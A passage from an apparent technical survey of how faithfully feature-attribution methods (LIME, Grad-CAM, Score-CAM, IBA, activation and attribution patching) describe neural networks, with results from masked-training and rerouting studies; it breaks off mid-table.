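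In the same experiment, random search had better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, across the first five datasets in the table and both kinds of training. This shows that LIME's selections were far from the best available for the same amount of computation. It doesn't prove that random search describes the network better in general, because random search directly optimises the score used to judge it, while LIME fits a linear model and takes the largest slopes. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better than random search in 7 of the 10 comparisons.

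Only one method consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random selections, repeatedly swaps selected words for unselected ones, and keeps each swap that improves the score. On BoolQ with ordinary training, this raised comprehensiveness from 55.78 to 72.78.

### Masked training for images

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of ImageNet photographs with black patches. They use "missingness bias" to mean the errors caused by the patches themselves. As they covered more of each photograph, an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the photograph covered, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original one.

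The bias made LIME's maps depend heavily on the replacement colour. The team ran LIME with eight colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair. For the ResNet, maps made with different colours agreed barely more than random maps would.

They then tested whether LIME's maps were specific to the network being explained. They ranked the image patches in four ways: with LIME on that network, with LIME on a copy trained from a different random seed, with LIME on a different type of network, and at random. For each ranking, they covered the top patches and counted how often the network's answer changed. All four rankings changed the ordinary ResNet's answers at about the same rate. After training with a random half of the patches blacked out, the network's own LIME ranking changed its answers most often. This is the best evidence that masked training helps, because it compares a network's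 explanation with that of a near-identical network. A test that only rewarded finding the object would probably not distinguish the two.

Vision transformers didn't need this training. They handle an image as a set of patches, so researchers can remove a patch instead of painting over it. When Jain and colleagues removed patches, the transformer's own LIME ranking was the best of the four without retraining, and masked training made little difference.

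In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) trained convolutional networks on images with random pixels and small squares set to zero. Accuracy on intact images fell from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food 101.

The test sets pixels to zero in two separate runs, one from the highest attribution score down and the other from the lowest up. The class's raw score should fall quickly in the first run and stay high in the second, so the measure is the area between the two curves. The table shows this area for Food 101, and higher values are better. Unlike absolute attribution scores, signed scores distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

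| Attribution | Ordinary training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Squared SmoothGrad scored highest with ordinary training, but all three signed methods overtook it after masked training. Removing the pixels with the most negative attributions should raise the class score, because it removes evidence against the class. With ordinary training, the class score fell immediately, which Brocki and Chung blame on the damage done by the holes. After masked training, it rose at first, as expected.

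Brocki and Chung's scores improved, while most of Hase and colleagues' got worse, because the measures react differently to damage from masking. Comprehensiveness measures a single drop in the network's output, which the damage makes larger. Brocki and Chung's measure subtracts one curve from another, so the damage partly cancels out, but the damage can also hide a real difference between the curves. Their result doesn't show whether the test became more accurate or the network trained on perturbed inputs became easier to explain with gradients.

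Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, asked whether faithfulness tests rank methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

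They ranked 12 explanation methods with eight tests on five image datasets. Training on masked and blurred images raised alpha by 0.06 on average. Adding small adversarial changes to the images and a loss that discourages overconfidence brought the average gain to 0.08. The effect varied widely. On photographs of cars, training with masking and the new loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one test but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.42 for another.

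A higher alpha means that a test is more consistent, but a consistent test can still be wrong. A test that always preferred blurry maps would have a high alpha too. Gomez and Mouchère also based their training masks on the network's own activations. Unlike random masks, these might reveal the class through their shape, as Rong and colleagues found for ROAR.

### Models designed for testing

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train a model on masked text so that anyone can later test its explanations. They leave half of each training batch intact and, in the other half, mask a random share of each text's words, from 0 to 100%. RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on any of 16 datasets, though it needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. The larger version sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial tasks.

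With every word masked, a classifier can do no better than give the most common answer. Ordinary networks did worse than that, while networks trained on masked inputs matched it. Training on random masks might still not prepare a network for a faithfulness test, where an explanation determines which words are masked. Madsen and colleagues checked this with a statistical test on the hidden activations, and generally found no sign that the explanation-based masks were out-of-distribution for the masked-trained networks. Such a test can miss a difference, but ROAR's designers assumed their modified inputs were in-distribution without checking.

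Explanations were scored by masking the highest-ranked 10% of the words, recomputing the ranking, and repeating until no words were left. The score is how far accuracy fell below its level under random masking, averaged over the whole process. On film reviews, a search for the best masking order scored 56.4, occlusion 51.6, signed integrated gradients 31.8 and the plain gradient 12.2.

They conclude that masked training makes occlusion more faithful. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. They give no scores for the same methods on networks trained without masking, because they consider the test invalid for networks that haven't learned to handle masks. The test also favours occlusion, because both work by masking words.

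### Training the maps instead

Another approach changes the training objective instead of the inputs, adding a term that rewards certain properties of the explanation. Akter et al. studied one such method on brain scans with three types of tumour. The method rewards a network if its Grad-CAM map for a flipped or cropped scan matches the original scan's map after the same flip or crop. The training doesn't use outlines of the tumours, so any increase in overlap between the maps and those outlines is a side effect.

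| Measure | Ordinary training | With map consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest-scoring pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total score in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps overlapped more with the tumours, but scores improved on one faithfulness test, got worse on another and didn't change on a third. Akter et al. conclude that better overlap is not evidence of better faithfulness. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and the differences in the faithfulness scores were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The study therefore shows no consistent gain in faithfulness, but it can't rule out a small one. Earlier work found that networks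 can identify the tumour type in this dataset from other parts of the scan, so a faithful map may need to highlight more than the tumour.

Training an explainer together with the classifier carries another risk. In their paper arguing for a new interpretability paradigm, Madsen and colleagues describe systems where one network selects features and another predicts from them. The selecting network often learned to encode the answer in its selection. For example, it could keep the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one, which would let the other network predict the sentiment from the word's position alone.

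### Is it still the same model?

Masked training produces a different network, so the explanations no longer describe the original. Hase and colleagues raise a similar concern about EVAL-X, an earlier method that judges explanations with a separate network trained for that purpose. If the masked-trained network is the one people use, this isn't a problem, because the explanation describes the network that makes the decisions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore insist that the tested model and the deployed model should be the same. Using a masked-trained network requires extra training and sometimes slightly lowers accuracy.

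The objection is strong if a network is already in use. A bank can't explain last year's loan refusals by training a new network. Even if the two networks gave the same answer for every applicant, they could use different features, as in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$.

One compromise is to use the new network only to test explanations of the original. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the network on random masks and test the original's explanations on the copy, never removing more features than the training masks did. To check the test, they added increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM maps, so that the correct ranking of the maps was from least to most noise. On CIFAR-100, they removed top-ranked pixels and measured how closely each test's ranking matched the correct one, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). An ordinary removal test scored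 −0.81, ROAR −0.99 and the new test 0.60. Removing only a random part of the top-ranked pixels, without fine-tuning, scored −0.20, so the fine-tuning substantially improved the test. But the copy may still have learned to use features that the original ignores.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the original network unchanged and correct only its outputs. If $z$ holds the raw class scores for a masked input, the corrected scores are

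$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the intact one. For a classifier with two classes, the correction has only six parameters. It worked best when they fit a separate correction for each share of features removed. They measured bias as the change in how often the network predicts each class when features are missing. Across medical images, medical questions and patient records, the correction often reduced this bias at least as much as retraining did, although retraining did better on brain scans. Built-in support for missing features, which had worked well for Jain and colleagues' transformers, increased the bias of a tree-based model on two sets of patient records.

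This weakens the case for retraining a network that is already in use. But the correction uses only the class scores, so two masked scans with the same scores get the same corrected prediction, even if the tumour is visible in only one. Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency on brain scans after the correction. Since the correction is fitted to keep the network's prediction the same when features are missing, it would tend to improve sufficiency even if the explanations selected the same patches as before.

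## What does reading the hidden layers add?

Some explanation methods avoid choosing a replacement value by using the activations of a hidden layer, computed on the intact photograph. They score each position in that layer and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph. Their drawback is that they must assume which pixels each hidden position represents.

### Class activation maps

A convolutional layer produces feature maps, each showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells. Software can save these maps while the network runs.

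Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applies to networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network pools each feature map into a single number by adding up or averaging its cells, and the class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $w^c_k$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. Changing the order of the sums gives

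$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}.$$

The map $M_c$ has one score per cell. These scores add up exactly to the class score, so the explanation is exact from the last convolutional layer onwards. It doesn't cover how the earlier layers turned pixels into activations.

For example, take two feature maps with weights 0.8 and −0.3:

$$0.8\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 0.3\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.8&0\\0&-0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

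The class score is 0.2. Many later methods drop negative values, which leaves only the top-left cell. A viewer then can't see that the bottom-right cell counted against the class, or that setting it to zero would raise the score to 0.8.

Many networks, including VGG16, don't have the final layers that CAM requires. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of such networks and retrained them, so the map explains the new network rather than the original. This usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

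### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to change the network. They weight each feature map by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Bigr).$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the network has the final layers that CAM requires, the gradient is the same at every cell of a feature map and proportional to $w^c_k$, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map without its negative values, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

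Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes, and because localisation was worse when the maps included them. Dropping them should therefore improve localisation, but it can also hide part of what the model does, as the example above shows.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) points out that averaging the gradient also discards information about position. Suppose the class score is the top-left activation of a single map minus its bottom-right activation, and both activations are 1. The gradients are 1 and −1, so their average is 0 and the Grad-CAM map is blank, although the model uses both cells. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the two cells get values of 1 and −1.

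Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even the highest of these is weak, and the comparison tests faithfulness only if the occlusion maps are themselves faithful.

### Measuring the effect of each feature map

A gradient describes a small change, so a feature map with a large gradient may have little effect overall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, show a photograph where the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when the network saw only the region it highlighted. Their method measures this effect directly:

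1. Enlarge a feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the photograph by it, run the network and record the class score. Repeat this for every feature map.
3. Convert the scores into weights with a softmax.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps.

Score-CAM is similar to RISE but uses the network's own feature maps instead of random masks. It needs 512 masked images for VGG16, while RISE used 4,000. But it darkens the masked-out parts of the photograph, so it still has the problem of choosing a replacement value.

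The softmax also makes every weight positive. In the two-map example, suppose the masked images give the class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are then 0.62 and 0.38, and the map is

$$0.62\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} + 0.38\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix}0.62&0\\0&0.76\end{bmatrix}.$$

The cell that counted against the class now has the highest score.

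*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) alters the hidden layer instead of the photograph. It sets one feature map to zero at a time and bases that map's weight on how far the class score falls. This is occlusion applied to feature maps, so if two maps are each enough for the prediction, both get a weight of zero. Ablation does help when a single map has raised the score to its maximum, because the gradient there is zero but removing the map lowers the score.

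Both papers report the average drop, the percentage by which the class probability falls when only the highlighted pixels remain. Lower is better, as with sufficiency. Keeping half of the pixels in 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues found an average drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.0% for RISE, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 63.5% for Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask. Score-CAM had an advantage because it gives more weight to feature maps that keep the probability high on their own, which is nearly what the test measures. It also did better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.077 against 0.089) and insertion (0.386 against 0.357), but Wang and colleagues did not include RISE in this comparison.

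Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) report in their supplement that Ablation-CAM helped on VGG16. With 30% of the pixels kept, its average drop was 38.9%, compared with 43.4% for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, which has a much simpler final stage, the two methods were almost equal with 20% of the pixels kept, at 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM.

They also tested Grad-CAM++, which had beaten Grad-CAM in earlier work but did worse in their VGG16 test, with an average drop of 60.0%. They attribute the reversal to the size of the highlighted area. In the earlier comparison, Grad-CAM++ kept more of the picture, whereas they gave every method the same number of pixels. But Wang and colleagues also fixed the number of pixels on VGG16 and found Grad-CAM++ slightly better than Grad-CAM, so other details of the test must matter too.

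### Adding noise to a hidden layer

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, ask how little information a hidden layer can pass on while the network still gives the same answer. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution (IBA), mixes each activation $R$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2).$$

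At $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ noise replaces it entirely. The noise has the activation's mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ across the data, so it is closer than zeros to what the later layers normally receive. But the method draws noise for each activation independently, which destroys the usual correlations between activations, so the result may still be out-of-distribution. Activation patching, which copies activations from another run of the network, keeps more of these correlations.

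IBA measures the information that gets through by how far the distribution of $Z$ differs from pure noise. For an activation that lies $\rho$ standard deviations from its mean, this is

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac12\bigl[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\rho^2 - 1\bigr],$$

which becomes bits when divided by $\ln 2$. With $\rho = 1$, the cost is 0 bits at $\lambda = 0$, 0.64 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.2 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$.

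The method then chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the total information passed. It starts by letting nearly all the information through and takes 10 optimisation steps, each with 10 draws of noise. To get the attribution, it sums the bits over all feature maps at each cell and enlarges the result. This is close to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, but it penalises information instead of area.

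The calculation can only overestimate the information passed on, so Schulz and colleagues guarantee that the network can make its prediction without the regions that score zero. But the network may still have used those regions when there was no noise. If either of two clumps of bamboo is enough for the prediction, IBA can replace one with noise and give it a score of zero. The guarantee applies to cells of the hidden layer, so information from the pixels under a cell that scores zero may still reach the output through neighbouring cells.

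### Carrying the result back to the pixels

IBA's maps are blurry because they come from a coarse layer. At an earlier, finer layer, IBA removes too much, because it treats activations as independent and this makes it overestimate the information more in early layers. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a broom gradually disappears from the map as IBA is moved towards the input.

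Their method, InputIBA, starts from a deep layer and works back to the pixels:

1. Run IBA at a deep layer to find which activations the prediction needs.
2. Search for a mask and noise on the photograph that produce the same distribution of activations at that layer. A second network tries to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the search continues until they are hard to distinguish.
3. Fit a final mask on the pixels by balancing classification loss against information, as in IBA, but measure the information relative to the mask from step 2.

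The final mask is the attribution. Step 3 adds no penalty for keeping a pixel that the earlier mask let through completely. This makes the pixel map sharper than IBA's, but it also makes the map depend on the deep layer, so InputIBA will tend to miss any evidence that IBA missed there. Explaining one photograph took 24 seconds.

### Comparisons with perturbing the input alone

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with other methods on ImageNet's validation images. They replaced 14-by-14-pixel tiles with a constant value, once starting with the most important tiles and once with the least important. Like Brocki and Chung, they measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better.

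| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (14-by-14 squares) | 0.231 | 0.404 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| IBA | 0.571 | 0.585 |

The methods that read hidden layers clearly beat occlusion, even though the test works much like occlusion. But occlusion with small squares misses redundant evidence, so this was a weak version of input perturbation. IBA's small lead on VGG16 is less convincing, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on the same test and used published settings for the other methods. The result is mixed against RISE, a stronger input method. On ResNet50, Zhang and McMillan found that Grad-CAM did better than RISE on insertion (0.563 against 0.480) but worse on deletion (0.139 against 0.125).

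Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR, the retraining test, on CIFAR-10 in 2021. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. It fell much sooner with Grad-CAM, IBA, InputIBA and extremal perturbations. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than IBA and InputIBA, even though extremal perturbations don't read any hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoother maps had an advantage, and blurring InputIBA's maps did make them score as well as those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. This fits what Song and colleagues later found about ROAR. The results give no reason to think that a method needs to read hidden layers to score well.

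*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, of ten methods on four networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an early layer for the CAM methods. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better. LayerCAM weights each activation by its own gradient when that gradient is positive.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny (transformer) |
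|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Across the five CAM methods and four networks, CAM beat LIME in 19 of 20 comparisons and KernelSHAP in 17 of 20. No method was best throughout, and the scores varied widely between photographs.

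The measure, ARCC, is the harmonic mean of faithfulness (the ROAD score), the compactness of the map, and how little the map changes when the method explains the masked photograph. Domeniconi and colleagues raised the values of one Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which spreads out the highlighting but keeps the order of the pixels. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Some of the CAM methods' advantage may therefore come from compact maps.

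The same study casts doubt on average drop, the main measure used to evaluate Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Average drop gives a perfect score to a map that highlights the whole photograph. On artificial images where the correct answer was known, it also agreed with that answer least of the measures tested. Wang and colleagues, and Desai and Ramaswamy, avoided rewarding maps that highlight everything by fixing the number of pixels kept.

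### Coarse maps and the choice of layer

Enlarging a 14-by-14 map to 224 by 224 pixels turns each cell into a block 16 pixels wide. Software usually blends neighbouring cells to hide the blocks, which produces a smooth picture with details that the network never computed. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that this blending ignores how many pixels influence a cell. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes that the enlarged maps look more natural to people because their highlighted areas are connected, but this makes the maps more plausible, not more faithful.

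Coarse maps also miss small objects. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, an image network, so that its final maps had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the altered network was slightly worse at classifying images. *FeatUp* (2024) leaves the network unchanged and trains a separate component to sharpen its feature maps.

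Earlier layers have finer maps, often 56 by 56, but they mostly respond to edges and textures, which many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM got much worse at distinguishing classes at earlier layers. Domeniconi and colleagues try to combine fine detail with class specificity by multiplying the maps from an early layer and all the later layers they use. A pixel stays highlighted only if every map highlights it, so evidence missing from any one map is lost. Multiplying the maps raised ARCC for four of the five CAM methods on each of the three convolutional networks.

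Combining layers may help less on other measures. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) tested a multi-layer method on 180 images from each of two datasets. The method had the highest insertion score on medical images, but its lead over the single-layer HiResCAM was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two were indistinguishable on everyday photographs.

The layer at which attributions are computed can also change which method looks best. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) ran a deletion test on ResNet-18 at different layers. At the input layer, RISE produced one of the two steepest initial drops in confidence, while Grad-CAM produced the smallest. At the final layer, most methods changed the prediction at the first deletion step. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also finds no consistent ranking of CAM methods across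 networks and settings, though Score-CAM did better than most.

### Does a cell still correspond to a place?

Every method that enlarges a hidden layer's map assumes that a cell near the top left describes the top left of the photograph. Convolutions make this reasonable, because shifting the photograph shifts the activations with it. But a cell in a deep layer depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the block of pixels it colours in the enlarged map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that nothing guarantees these two areas match neatly.

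Suppose a layer moved every pattern one cell to the right. If the network then averages each map over all positions, its class scores stay the same, apart from effects at the edges. The CAM heat map, however, shifts by 16 pixels, so it highlights the wrong pixels even though the scores for the hidden cells are still exact.

The assumption also failed for text when Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to a recurrent network, which reads a review word by word and carries information forward. IBA gave nearly every word in their example a high score. InputIBA, which works at the input instead, picked out more relevant words.

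Transformers make the correspondence less certain for images too. Attention lets each patch collect information from patches anywhere in the image, so after several layers the activations at one position may describe something elsewhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says it is unclear whether the assumption holds for these networks. A standard vision transformer also keeps the same grid of patches at every depth, so choosing an earlier layer doesn't give a finer map.

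Domeniconi and colleagues' results for Swin-Tiny are consistent with this concern. Multiplying maps across layers, which helped on most convolutional networks, lowered the scores of four of the five CAM methods on Swin-Tiny. ShapleyCAM, for example, fell from 0.28 to 0.09, while Score-CAM rose from 0.41 to 0.50. Score-CAM may do better because it masks the photograph with each feature map and runs the network again, so a map that points to the wrong place should get less weight. These results may not hold for other transformers, because Swin-Tiny limits attention to small windows and merges patches as it goes deeper.

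## Can an explanation pass the output tests and still misdescribe the computation?

Insertion and deletion measure only the network's output, so they can't detect when a masked photograph produces the same output as the original through different hidden features. Suppose one hidden channel responds to a dog's face, another responds to furry texture, and the score for "dog" is the larger of the two activations. On the original photograph, the activations are 1 and 0. A mask that breaks the picture into speckles might change them to 0 and 1. The score is 1 both times, so the mask does well on insertion, but the network now relies on texture, which played no part in its original answer.

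### Optimising the insertion score

Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They distinguish output faithfulness, whether the highlighted features control the output, from internal faithfulness, whether those features do so through the computation that produced the original prediction.

To find out what the insertion test rewards, they optimised masks for it directly. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), finds five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of a photograph $x$, each lying inside the next larger one. For a mask $\alpha$ that should keep $k$ pixels, it minimises

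$$-f_y\bigl(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot r\bigr) + \beta\,\Bigl|\sum_u \alpha_u - k\Bigr|,$$

where $f_y$ is the raw class score and $r$ is a plain colour that changes at random at every step. The average of the five masks ranks the pixels.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO's insertion area was 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50. The best of 11 existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. EQO's deletion areas, 0.185 and 0.207, were the worst of any method, which might have been a warning. But EQO still ranks first by a wide margin when the deletion area is subtracted from the insertion area.

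Zhang and McMillan then tested whether these scores depended on the original computation:

1. Run the network on the original photograph and find the channel in the last convolutional block whose removal lowers the class probability most. Set it to zero.
2. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half of its original value.
3. Run the insertion test with all of these channels at zero, and divide the result by the ordinary insertion area.

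The ratio, $\rho$, is the share of the score that remains after the channels are zeroed. In the dog example it would be 1, because zeroing the face channel ruins the original prediction but doesn't affect the speckled image. For EQO, $\rho$ was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. For the other methods in the main comparison, including Grad-CAM, RISE and extremal perturbations, it was 0.36 to 0.46. Zeroing the same number of random channels in VGG16 preserved more than 99% of every method's score, so the drops came from which channels were zeroed rather than their number. EQO's ratio was also well above the others at two earlier layers and with two other stopping points.

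Another test used a completely black image. Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on it once for each of the 999 classes that the network didn't already predict, and applied the resulting mask. Across six networks, the masked image was classified as the requested class in 93% to 100% of cases. The replacement value was the dataset's average colour, so a mask could create a pattern by blending that colour with the black in some places, and the evidence for the class came from the mask rather than the image. Fong and Vedaldi had encountered the same problem in 2017, when one of their masks added swirls to a cup.

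The hidden activations are harder to interpret. In VGG16's last convolutional block, EQO's masked images produced activations much further from the original, by squared distance, than those of any other method. But integrated gradients had a lower cosine similarity to the original than EQO (0.26 against 0.34), and only 36% of its score survived the channel test. Distance from the original activations alone therefore doesn't establish rerouting.

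### Filtering the gradient

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the search for masks. Let $h$ be a hidden activation on the original photograph and $\tilde h$ the same activation on the masked one. The search normally pushes $\tilde h$ in whichever direction raises the class score. ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero when this would move $\tilde h$ further from $h$. This rule, Value Matching, does not change the network's weights or its forward calculation. A looser rule, Inactivated Binary Matching, blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original. A third, Activated Value Matching, blocks only decreases below the original value.

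The table shows the results for VGG16 on ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score surviving | Black images given the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO, no filter | 0.729 | 0.185 | 79% | 94.7% |
| Value Matching | 0.512 | 0.117 | 36% | 0.1% |
| Inactivated Binary Matching | 0.566 | 0.081 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Activated Value Matching | 0.557 | 0.080 | 42% | 95.2% |
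| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 39% | not tested |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 36% | not tested |

Value Matching loses most of EQO's advantage on insertion, but its dependence on the original channels rises, though only to RISE's level. Inactivated Binary Matching keeps more of the advantage and improves deletion. Activated Value Matching passes the channel test but almost always fails the black-image test, so a method can look sound on either test alone.

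The filter also made the maps more coherent. EQO's maps were scattered fragments for all 100 photographs in one check, while none of 300 Value Matching maps were. Each map took 1.58 seconds to produce, compared with 6.34 for RISE, but unlike RISE, the filter needs access to the hidden layers.

The separation was weaker on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, where the test masks image patches inside the network instead of zeroing channels. EQO kept 45% of its score and Value Matching kept 40%, but two existing methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, kept 47% and 46%. By this measure, a method built to exploit the insertion test looks no worse than ordinary ones. The black-image test still clearly separated EQO (99.5%) from Value Matching (0.1%).

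Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that $\rho$ can be used to rank methods but not to determine how much departure from the original computation is too much, since masking an image always changes the hidden activations. The ratio depends on the layer, the greedy choice of channels and the use of zero as the replacement value, which may itself create unnatural activations. Replacing channels with their mean sometimes gave ratios above one. They demonstrated rerouting only on images masked with plain colours or blur, and think more realistic replacements might limit it.

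### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden activation with one that the network produced for another real input, instead of with zero. Suppose a language model reads "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", and a second prompt has Mary giving the book. The model should continue with "Mary" after the first prompt and "John" after the second. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
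2. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved output from the first.
3. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from "John" towards "Mary".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

A large shift means that the component carries information that distinguishes the prompts. One can also do the reverse and patch an activation from the second prompt into a run on the first. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying models that score responses, Nadaf (2026) describes restoring an activation as a test of sufficiency and corrupting one as a test of necessity. The two tests can disagree for the same reason that sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one fully recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous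 Effects* argues that interventions miss some causes when several are independently sufficient.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. Let $M(a)$ be the measured output as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching makes to it. The exact effect and the estimate are

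$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Attribution patching uses a gradient to predict the effect of a large change, so it can fail as pixel gradients do. For example, the output $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$ rises quickly and then levels off. Its gradient at $a = 0$ is 1, so if patching raises $a$ from 0 to 3, attribution patching predicts that the output will rise by 3, but it can't rise by more than 1.

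### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation, which uses the matrix of second derivatives $H$:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

This needs one more backward pass. The size of the added term divided by the size of $\hat\Delta$ also gives a reliability score, for which they suggest treating values above about 0.3 as a warning. If the change is large, they split it into $K$ steps and correct each one. In the example, $H = -1$ at the starting point, which gives:

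| Change in $a$ | Exact effect | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
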